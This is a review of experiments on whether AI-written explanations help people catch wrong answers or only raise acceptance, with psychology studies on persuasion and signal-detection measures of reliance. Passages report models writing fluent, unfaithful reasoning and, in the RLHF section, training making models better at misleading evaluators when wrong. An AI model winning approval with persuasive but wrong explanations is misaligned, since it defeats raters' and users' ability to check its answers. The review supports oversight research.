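# Plausible explanations that lead evaluators to accept wrong answers

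## How an explanation can mislead the person checking an answer

Large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, usually give an explanation with their answer, such as a paragraph supporting a yes or no, or the working for a maths problem. The evaluator is the person who has to decide whether the answer is right, or whether to act on it. Experiments, most of them from 2020 onwards, give much less support than one would expect to the idea that explanations help evaluators catch mistakes. Much of the case for building AI systems that explain themselves rests on that idea.

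In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) prepared an AI answer of "yes" to the question of whether all people are born with fingerprints. The answer came with a short justification that fingerprints form between the 10th and 16th weeks of gestation, that genes and environment both shape them, and that even identical twins have different ones, so everyone has them at birth. This is wrong because people with adermatoglyphia, a rare genetic disorder, are born with smooth fingertips. But a reader who has never heard of the disorder has nothing to object to, since the details about gestation and twins are roughly what a textbook would give. The mistake is the unstated assumption that fingerprints develop in everybody the way they usually do.

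Kim and her colleagues took their questions from two National Geographic Kids books of odd facts and kept twelve that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer. They then had ChatGPT write one justification for the right answer to each question and one for the wrong answer. The model made the fingerprint error because the researchers asked it why "yes" was correct. They noted that these justifications looked much like what ChatGPT wrote when simply asked the question. It is a separate question whether a wrong answer picked by an experimenter misleads people as much as one the model produces on its own.

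### Four possible outcomes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, give the possible outcomes of checking an answer the names that most researchers use. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one counts as appropriate reliance. The percentages in the table come from the main experiment by Kim and her colleagues, in which 308 American adults each saw eight answers from a fictional AI system, four of them wrong. The percentages cover the answers without links to sources.

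| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Appropriate reliance: 67.2% without an explanation, 78.2% with one | Underreliance: 32.8% without, 21.8% with |
| Answer is wrong | Overreliance: 78.2% without, 82.8% with | Appropriate reliance: 21.8% without, 17.2% with |

The explanations raised overreliance by 4.6 percentage points, but they also raised acceptance of correct answers by 11 points. Averaged over correct and incorrect answers, participants were slightly more accurate with explanations (47.7%) than without (44.5%). An explanation can therefore make people worse at catching errors while improving their overall accuracy. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm an accepted error does.

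Even without an explanation, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because Kim and her colleagues had kept the questions that most people get wrong. Someone who already believed that everyone has fingerprints would have agreed with the AI without relying on it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that simple agreement doesn't distinguish such people from those who relied on the AI, and that some researchers instead record a person's own answer first and count how often the person switches. Researchers can also include a control group that sees the answer alone. Without that group, the explanations would seem to have caused the 82.8% in the table, although the rate was nearly as high without them.

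Overreliance is a behavior, whereas trust is a feeling. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, and that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system will score well even though they are only complying. Psychologists measure how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones (discrimination, or d′) separately from how readily that person accepts any answer (the acceptance threshold).

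### Kinds of explanation

The word "explanation" covers several kinds of text and display that evaluators see. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) illustrates the differences by printing several of them for one maths problem, integrating x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The AI's answer, π²/4 − 2, is correct.

The longest version of the explanation is the reasoning trace, the text that some models produce before they answer. In this example, DeepSeek R1 recalls a symmetry trick for integrals of this form, wonders whether the trick is always valid, derives it again, integrates by parts and looks for its result among the options. A summary of the trace keeps the method but leaves out the model's doubts. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries like this instead of the raw trace.

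The written justification came from a second model, DeepSeek V3, which the researchers gave the question and the finished answer and told to explain why the answer was correct. It wrote a clean proof. Researchers call this kind of justification post hoc because the model writes it after the answer has been fixed. In the two-sided version, the model also had to give reasons why the answer might be wrong. Since the answer was right, it could only list mistakes that someone might have made, such as a sign error in one step that would have led to π²/4 + 2, another of the options.

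Readers can easily mistake a model's written reasoning for a record of how it reached its answer, which it sometimes isn't. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When they reversed the question, the model reasoned that the two places are on different continents and too far apart for "south of" to mean much, and in 126 of 200 attempts it again answered no, which is wrong. Each explanation reads sensibly by itself, and the contradiction is visible only when the two are compared, which an ordinary user has no reason to do. Such contradictions were fairly rare. Over 4,834 pairs of questions,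 the rate ranged from 0.04% for the most consistent model tested to about 13% for the least.

Some explanations only highlight parts of the text being judged. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had an AI judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and explained each verdict by highlighting the words that most influenced it. For questions from the American law school admission test, they used written justifications, because highlighting a few words cannot show a logical contradiction.

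Another kind of explanation is the advocate's argument. The experimenter assigns a person or a model an answer, right or wrong, and the advocate tries to convince a judge that it is correct, either alone (a consultancy) or against an opponent (a debate). This differs little from a post hoc justification, and ChatGPT's paragraph on fingerprints was in effect an advocate's argument.

### Why an explanation might help

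Bansal and colleagues describe the hope that people will become sceptical when an explanation doesn't make sense. In an experiment by Kim and her colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradicting explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by accident in three particular questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

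The flaw in the fingerprint paragraph is an omission, so there is no contradiction on the page for a reader to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study in which people read reasoning chains with deliberate flaws, suggests that omissions are hard to catch because readers may assume a missing step was too obvious to mention and never ask whether it holds.

An explanation could also help by making an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of accepting it. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, as with a reading-comprehension question, many will do neither. The researchers tested this with mazes for which a simulated AI proposed an exit. Explanations made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes but reduced it on harder ones. Overreliance also fell when explanations were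 easier to follow and when correct answers earned larger payments. The five studies, with 731 participants, suggest that overreliance is more a choice about effort than a fixed human weakness.

Mazes are a favorable case, though, because a route is much easier to check than to find. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only as far as they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation looks like. An evaluator who rereads the fingerprint paragraph, for example, won't learn about adermatoglyphia from it and has to find that fact elsewhere.

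### Why it might harm

The rival account holds that people often don't weigh the content of an explanation at all. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) start from the psychological theory that people think mostly by quick rules of thumb and only occasionally by slow analysis. Because checking every explanation is slow, they suggest that people instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, and that the mere presence of an explanation improves that impression.

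Kim and her colleagues asked participants to rate, from one to seven, how well each response justified its answer. Responses with explanations averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also seem to have reduced doubt. After a wrong answer, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 27.6% if there was one. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the reasoning traces and 83.0% of the post hoc justifications, even though a different model had written those justifications afterwards. These figures are rough, with 25 people in each group, but the gap is wide.

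In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers more efficiently with a model's explanation than with only the source PDF, with no loss of overall accuracy. But they also accepted more of the answers and trusted the AI more afterward. On more complex answers, such as lists and summaries, they were somewhat less accurate with the explanation.

### Human approval as a training signal

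Accepting a wrong answer can affect more than the person who accepts it, because developers use human approval to train models. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher predicted scores. Unless developers add another check, the truth of an answer affects this process only through the raters' judgment. If a rater approves a wrong answer, training treats that answer as a success, and the resulting adjustment reaches every later user. Kim and her colleagues suspect that models give explanations by default partly because people tend to prefer longer and more detailed responses. Ibrahim and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, add that raters often prefer confident-sounding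 answers whether or not they are correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) also provides evidence that training on an imperfect reward can make a model better at persuading evaluators when it is wrong.

### The questions under test

The most basic question is whether people accept wrong answers more often when they see an explanation than when they see only the answer. Bansal and colleagues, with 1,626 participants across three tasks, found that explanations increased accuracy when the AI was right and decreased it when the AI was wrong, so the net change was minimal. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpreted earlier work as showing that explanations either worsen overreliance or leave it unchanged. Telling these two outcomes apart takes a fairly large experiment, since the effect in the table above was under five points.

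The effect of an explanation may also depend on who is evaluating it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and a doctor reading a diagnosis may not behave like a member of the public reading about gorillas and jellyfish. Motivation may matter as well as knowledge. When Buçinca and colleagues made people think before following the AI, for example by having them commit to their own answer first, those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

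If one-sided explanations mislead people, showing them the opposing evidence as well might help. Bansal and colleagues tested a modest version of this idea in a pilot study with 50 people in each group. They highlighted the words in a beer review that supported the AI's verdict and, in another colour, the words that opposed it. The explanations were less likely to lead people to accept the AI's mistakes when both sets of words were highlighted, but participants who saw only the supporting words did better on the task overall.

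## Psychology experiments on why reasons persuade whatever their quality

Psychologists were studying why reasons persuade people long before AI systems could give explanations. Their experiments can isolate causes that studies of AI explanations usually mix together, because an experimenter can give people an empty reason, or only one side of a dispute, and keep everything else the same. The results suggest that reasons can persuade people in several separate ways regardless of their quality, and each has different implications for evaluators. Some of the best-known results are considerably weaker than their reputation suggests.

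### A reason as a sign of competence

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the most famous of these experiments. Experimenters approached 120 people who were about to use a copier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. They gave either no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the favour was small, meaning that the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. The researchers concluded that people were following a script of agreeing to a favour when given a reason, without attending to what the reason was.

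When the favour was large, 24% of people agreed whether they heard the empty reason or no reason, compared with 42% of those who heard the real one. Popular accounts tend to leave out this result.

The small-favour result rests on little data, as the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) points out in *Mindlessness in the Interpretation of a Study on Mindlessness*. The groups had about 15 people each, so the jump from 60% to 93% is the difference between nine people and fourteen. Over small and large favours together, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of 11, which is compatible with no effect. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, reused the original requests at copying machines in two studies and could not reproduce the finding in either, although she did not repeat the experiment exactly. In another of her studies, people agreed less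 often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. Langer and her colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than that any reason will do.

Weak evidence can even make a prediction seem less likely than no evidence would, according to experiments by the Brown psychologists Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and Adam Darlow (Brown University, 2011). One of their examples of weak evidence was a $250 tax credit for buying a hybrid car.

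Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the copier idea on software. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who likes salad least of all foods, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose the salad, but four of the ten who saw a real explanation did, as did four of the ten who saw an empty one. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones.

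With groups this small, a split of four to none would occur by chance about 9% of the time, and the researchers describe their results without testing them. The "empty" explanation also included a claim, that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four who took the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have believed that claim rather than responded to the mere form of a reason. The salad was also an unwelcome answer rather than a wrong one. Still, the researchers make a good suggestion that studies of explanations should include an empty explanation as a control, to separate any benefit of the content from the benefit of having an explanation at all.

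There is better evidence that irrelevant science can make bad explanations more persuasive. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and her colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans had traced the curse to circuits in the frontal lobe, a remark that explained nothing. Such remarks raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students on a neuroscience course, but not among 48 experts, who rated good explanations lower when they included one.

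Later work confirms that the effect exists but is modest. *Replicating the 'Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations' Effect in a Classroom Experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants that found a mild effect on laypeople's ratings. The effect was stronger on how satisfied people felt, or how well they thought they understood, than on mock jurors' verdicts. This difference matters for AI, where the harm comes from accepting a wrong answer.

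In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) had people rate explanations from −3 to +3. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by about 0.23 points and extra length by about 0.22. Quality had a larger effect, with good explanations rated 0.71 points above circular ones. In another experiment, people chose between a good and a bad explanation or could call them equal. They picked the good one 63.5% of the time when neither mentioned the brain, but only 51.7% of the time when only the bad one did. Plain references to "brain scans" worked as well as technical terms such as "fMRI" and "parietal lobe". Many participants said the brain references had impressed them, and one wrote that they made an explanation seem "more factual".

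If AI explanations persuade in this way, as Buçinca and colleagues suspect, their length and technical look should affect how persuasive they are, as well as their presence. Explanations should raise acceptance of wrong answers about as much as right ones, since both come with the same outward signs, and an empty explanation should work nearly as well as a real one. But this cannot fully account for how people respond, because someone who looked only at the form of the text would not have noticed the contradictions that seem to have made Kim's participants more sceptical.

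### Coherence taken for truth

People also become more confident in a claim when they try to explain why it might be true. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which participants explained or imagined a possibility and then judged it more likely. He proposes that to explain a claim, a person temporarily assumes it is true and asks how well it would account for the evidence. This assumption affects how they frame the problem, which information they look for and how they weigh it, so they give less consideration to alternatives. Someone explaining why a certain team will win the final, for example, will think of its good defence but may not think of the other team's.

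Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, proposed that people are overconfident partly because, even without prompting, they look for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen and disregard evidence against it. Their participants became better judges of their own accuracy when they had to write down reasons against an answer. Writing down reasons in favour didn't help, presumably because people were already thinking of those.

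Most of this evidence concerns people who produced the explanation themselves. An evaluator reading a model's explanation may be more detached. Even so, it is hard to follow an argument without briefly supposing that its conclusion is true. Tešić and Hahn also say that research has consistently found that people are more confident in a claim when it comes with an explanation.

Coherence loses most of its value as evidence when a language model writes the explanation, because the model can write a fluent, consistent case for either answer, as ChatGPT did for Kim and her colleagues. If this account is right, we should expect evaluators to catch explanations that contradict themselves but miss those that leave out a fact, as the fingerprint paragraph does.

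### The missing side

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, used short summaries of legal disputes to test whether people make allowances when they know they have heard only one side. In one dispute, a union official sued a drugstore for false arrest after the manager called the police on him for insisting on talking to employees on the shop floor. Some participants read both sides' arguments. Others read neutral background and one side's arguments, and the researchers told them repeatedly that this was all they were getting. Everyone then predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides would find for the plaintiff.

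Participants who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes on average, those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5, and those who read both predicted 11.3. The arguments added no facts to the background, so all three groups had the same information. The one-sided readers were also slightly more confident, giving narrower ranges for their predictions, but they were no more accurate and sometimes less so. When the researchers replaced the written arguments with videos of actors playing lawyers, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from about three votes to five. It was widest in cases where both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments.

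In the last experiment, half the participants had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read, before they made their prediction. Answering this one question cut the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average they expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so the participants who weren't asked had probably just not thought about the other side's arguments, rather than assumed they were weak.

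An AI system's explanation is usually a case for one answer, much like the plaintiff's summary. Telling evaluators that it is one-sided, or that the system makes mistakes, should therefore reduce their bias toward that answer less than one would hope, and the bias should be largest on close questions. Asking them how strong the case for a different answer would be might help more, but only if they can guess the opposing arguments. Brenner and his colleagues deliberately kept those arguments simple enough to guess from the background, whereas nobody can guess that a rare genetic disorder exists. Participants were also predicting other people's votes rather than deciding what was true, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

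### The feeling of understanding

People are poor judges of how well they understand things. In a 2002 study, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had participants rate their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated themselves again. *Understanding, Fast and Shallow*, a later study of the same effect, reports that the ratings fell after people wrote the explanations. Rozenblit and Keil named this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was greater for mechanisms like these than for facts such as national capitals, or for the plots of films.

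Explaining something made people less sure of themselves here, which is compatible with Koehler's result because the tasks differ. Someone explaining why something might be true needs only one story that fits, while someone explaining how a zipper works has to supply every step in order and discovers which ones are missing. *Subjective Understanding Is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses another possible cause of the illusion, which is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work together.

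Reading an explanation spares people the work that would have exposed gaps in their understanding. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that learners are particularly prone to overrate their understanding when someone explains things to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a recent essay, predicts that this illusion will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get. The feeling of understanding also doesn't follow accuracy closely. According to *People's Explanatory Preferences for Scientific Phenomena*, people tend to prefer longer explanations and those with more causes, and simply giving the phenomenon a name makes them like an explanation better.

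If this holds for AI explanations, people will feel satisfied and stop asking questions whether or not they have learned anything that bears on the answer. The drop in follow-up questions that Kim and her colleagues saw looks like an example, although people who had been persuaded would also ask fewer questions. One possible remedy is to have evaluators reconstruct the argument step by step before they accept it. This seems promising for a mathematical proof or a diagnosis that depends on a mechanism, but it probably wouldn't help with an explanation whose only flaw is a missing fact.

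### When people judge arguments well

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber take a more favourable view of how well people judge arguments. They hold that reasoning evolved for arguing with others rather than for thinking alone. On their view, people are lazy and one-sided when they produce reasons for their own opinions, because speakers gain by persuading, but they are much more demanding about the reasons others offer them, since believing something false would harm them. Someone who checks an AI system's explanation would therefore be doing the part of reasoning that people are good at.

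A 2016 experiment by Mercier and colleagues, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, suggests that people examine reasons more critically when they think the reasons are someone else's. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave their reasons, then judged reasons they believed came from other people. One of these arguments was actually their own, and the experimenters had presented a different answer as theirs. Of the participants who didn't notice the switch, more than half rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when its conclusion was wrong. This scrutiny helped, but participants thought they were reading a case against an answer they had already given, which is a strong reason to look for faults. An evaluator who has no answer of their own, or who already agrees with the AI, doesn't have that reason.

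Much of the evidence above supports Mercier and Sperber more than summaries of it usually suggest. Weisberg and her colleagues found that people generally preferred good explanations to circular ones. People at the copying machine seem to have considered the reason once the favour became large, which fits the idea that people check more when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. Folkes's participants distinguished between someone who was ill and someone who was impatient.

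Experts can apparently recognise irrelevant material from their own field, but it is less certain that they will notice a circular argument. In an online study of 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise, as Weisberg's original study had suggested. But they found no sign that expertise made people better at telling good explanations from circular ones, and some experienced neuroscientists gave high marks to explanations that only restated the result. An earlier study that they discuss did find a wide gap, with experts rating good explanations at 1.53 and bad ones at −0.66.

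Paying attention to the explanation can cause errors too. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations Considered Harmful*, gave 22 students logic puzzles with answers from a simulated AI. In one, the correct move was to discard the word "flowers" from a list because the other words were all names of flowers. The AI gave that answer but explained that the others were colours. Students did worse when a correct answer came with an irrelevant explanation like this than when the explanation made sense, and they were not significantly less confident. The two conditions used different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. If they don't, the students were judging answers by their explanations when they could have checked the answers directly.

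Mercier and Sperber's view should therefore hold best when evaluators know something about the subject, have a reason to doubt the answer, and can find the flaw in the text itself. Most people meet none of these conditions on the fingerprint question.

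## Measuring whether explanations improve judgment or only raise acceptance

An explanation should lead people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones if they judge arguments as well as Mercier and Sperber believe, but more of both if they take any explanation as a sign of competence. Results are often harder to interpret. In the main experiment by Kim and her colleagues, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6. These figures alone aren't enough to tell whether participants became better judges or only easier to convince. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how well people notice faint sights and sounds, can separate the two.

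### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that each answer gives the evaluator an impression of how likely it is to be right. It also assumes that these impressions form two bell curves, one for wrong answers and a higher-centred one for right answers. The curves overlap because some wrong answers look good and some right ones look doubtful. The evaluator accepts every answer whose impression is above a cut-off. Discrimination, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. The acceptance threshold, c, is the distance from the point midway between the centres to the cut-off.

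Nobody can observe these impressions directly, but researchers can estimate both numbers from how often people accept right and wrong answers:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

The function z gives the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a given percentage of the curve below it. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.25 for 60%, −0.25 for 40% and 1.28 for 90%. Researchers use it because equal differences in percentages don't reflect equal changes in impressions. Going from 90% to 99% takes a much larger change in impressions than going from 50% to 59%.

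When d′ is 0, the evaluator accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. When c is 0, the evaluator is as good at accepting right answers as at rejecting wrong ones. When c is negative, the evaluator accepts answers more readily.

Suppose evaluators see 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Without an explanation, they accept 60 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.51 and a c of 0. With explanation A, they accept 75 and 57. The z-values are 0.67 and 0.18, so d′ is about 0.50 and c is about −0.43. The evaluators accept more answers of both kinds but are no better at telling right from wrong. With explanation B, they accept 70 and 30, so d′ rises to about 1.05 and c stays at 0. They are much better at telling right from wrong and no more inclined to accept answers overall.

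The criterion c can fall because the evaluator became more lenient or because the explanation made every answer look better by the same amount. Both lead to the same acceptance rates, so we can't tell from c which one happened.

The percentages from Kim and her colleagues give a d′ of −0.33 without explanations and −0.17 with them, and a c of −0.61 without and −0.86 with. With explanations, participants were somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones and also more willing to accept either. Their d′ stayed below zero because most people get these questions wrong.

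### When accepting more is an improvement

Explanation A doesn't help evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones, but it can still make them more accurate. Without it, they judge 60% of right answers and 60% of wrong answers correctly, so their accuracy is 60% however often the AI is right. With it, they judge 75% of right answers and 43% of wrong ones correctly. If half the AI's answers are right, their accuracy falls to 59%. If 80% are right, it rises to about 69% (0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 43).

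Suppose an explanation raises evaluators' accuracy by g percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by h points when the AI is wrong. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, the net change in accuracy is p × g − (1 − p) × h, which is positive only if p is greater than h/(g + h).

For explanation A, g is 15 and h is 17, so the explanation helps only if the AI is right more than 53% of the time. In the experiment by Kim and her colleagues, g is 11 and h is 4.6, so the explanations help only if the AI is right more than about 29% of the time. Their AI was right half the time, above that threshold, so participants' accuracy rose.

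An explanation that raises acceptance of right and wrong answers equally still improves people's accuracy if the AI is right more than half the time, as any reasonably good AI will be. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) seem to have found a case of this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved people's accuracy by making them follow the advice more often, whether or not it was correct. With an AI this accurate, accepting right and wrong advice alike 10 percentage points more often adds about 5 points of accuracy.

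The rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, h must be multiplied by k. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, explanation A does more harm than good once k exceeds about 3.5. k could easily be that high for someone checking drug doses, but probably isn't for someone choosing a film.

### Where other measures mislead

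The table shows how explanations A and B look under the measures that researchers commonly report.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| c | 0 | −0.43 | 0 |
| Agreement rate, AI right 50% of the time | 50% | 66% | 50% |
| Accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | 60% | 59% | 70% |
| Accuracy, AI right 80% of the time | 60% | 69% | 70% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong, AI right 50% of the time | 40% | 43% | 30% |
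| Share of accepted answers that are wrong, AI right 80% of the time | 14% | 16% | 10% |

The agreement rate is the share of all answers that people accept. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 8 report it. Explanation B doubles d′ without changing the agreement rate.

Accuracy is the most common measure, reported in 16 of the 22 studies. When the AI is right 80% of the time, A and B have almost the same accuracy. Above about 84%, A scores higher, because rejecting answers from such an accurate system is usually a mistake. Someone who accepted everything without reading it would score higher than both. Accuracy in a yes-or-no check also counts rejecting a wrong answer as a success, although the evaluator may not know the right answer.

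Accuracy can also stay almost the same while evaluators catch far fewer errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 AI models judge answers to questions about images. Plain justifications cut the share of wrong answers that the models rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%, but accuracy fell by less than two points because the models also accepted more right answers. The justifications lowered c by 0.39 on average and had no clear effect on d′. These judges were models, so the result isn't direct evidence about people, but accuracy could hide the same kind of loss in human evaluators.

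Something similar may happen with human evaluators. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the kind of explanation people saw affected how much they relied on the AI, but their overall accuracy didn't change to match. People followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, and this difference was most noticeable among those who saw no explanation. This comparison was exploratory, so it is only suggestive.

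Users of the system probably care most about the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but this share depends heavily on the AI. In the table, it falls from 40% to 14% only because the AI improves, while the evaluators accept right and wrong answers at the same rates. Evaluators can also lower this share by being stricter. If they accepted only 23 of the 100 right answers and 11 of the 100 wrong ones, it would fall from 40% to 32%, with d′ about the same.

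Ibrahim and colleagues note that some researchers combine overreliance and underreliance into a sum or a ratio. The ratio can hide an improvement. It is 40 to 40 without an explanation and 30 to 30 with explanation B, so B appears to make no difference even though it reduces both kinds of error.

Poor results in the same experiment can also be blamed on either overreliance or underreliance, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and people accept 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they wrongly reject 4 and wrongly accept 18, which looks like overreliance. But their accuracy is 78%, and they would have reached 80% by accepting everything, so one could equally say that they relied on the AI too little. They lack the ability to tell which answers to reject.

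### Counting only the cases where people and the AI disagree

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had people answer first, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They counted only the cases where just one of the person's first answer and the AI's advice was right, which left out people who already agreed with the AI. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's right answer after starting with a wrong one. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own right answer when the AI's advice is wrong.

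In one experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and half of them also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. The highlights raised relative AI reliance, the share of cases in which people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance, the share in which people kept their correct answer when the AI was wrong, went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within chance. The researchers concluded that the highlights did more than make people follow advice more often.

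The data don't establish that explanations improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. If relative AI reliance is treated as the acceptance rate for right advice, and 100% minus relative self-reliance as the rate for wrong advice, then d′, which measures discrimination, rose from about 0.04 to 0.23, and c, the threshold for accepting advice, fell from 0.56 to 0.40. Only one of the two acceptance rates changed significantly, but that doesn't mean the two changes differed significantly from each other. Acceptance of right advice rose by about seven points more than acceptance of wrong advice, and the published test statistics imply a standard error of roughly six points on that gap, if the two rates vary independently. The results could reflect better discrimination or a lower threshold with some noise.

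Using only disagreements also creates another problem. In these cases, people who started out wrong get the right advice, and people who started out right get the wrong advice. Because people tend to be less sure when they are wrong, someone who defers to the AI whenever they feel unsure would have a positive d′ without having judged the AI's answer.

### Reanalysing existing experiments

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating human oversight of AI as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer must pick out the faulty outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this idea to ten existing datasets containing 41,809 choices by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. They also counted only the cases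 where the person and the AI disagreed.

Across the ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. People adopted its answer in only 34% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong and they were right. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either.

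This reluctance seems to contradict the experiment by Kim and her colleagues, where c was well below zero. Much of the difference probably arises because Berger and his colleagues leave out people who already agreed with the AI. Most people also find it harder to abandon an answer they have just given than to accept one they have no opinion on.

Whether people would do better with a lower threshold for accepting the AI's advice depended on the task. On hotel reviews the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%, so taking more of its advice would have helped. On book reviews people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people mainly needed to get better at telling right advice from wrong. Berger and his colleagues propose that the person and the AI answer independently, with a second person settling any disagreement. They estimate that in all ten datasets this was more accurate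 than giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

Four of the datasets also included a total of 16 conditions with explanations, which added 50,390 choices. Berger and his colleagues found no clear overall pattern in either d′ or c compared with advice alone. This is the broadest application of signal detection to AI explanations among the studies here, and it does not support the claim that explanations sharpen judgment or that they generally lower the threshold for acceptance.

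I would put limited weight on it, though, as evidence about plausible written arguments.

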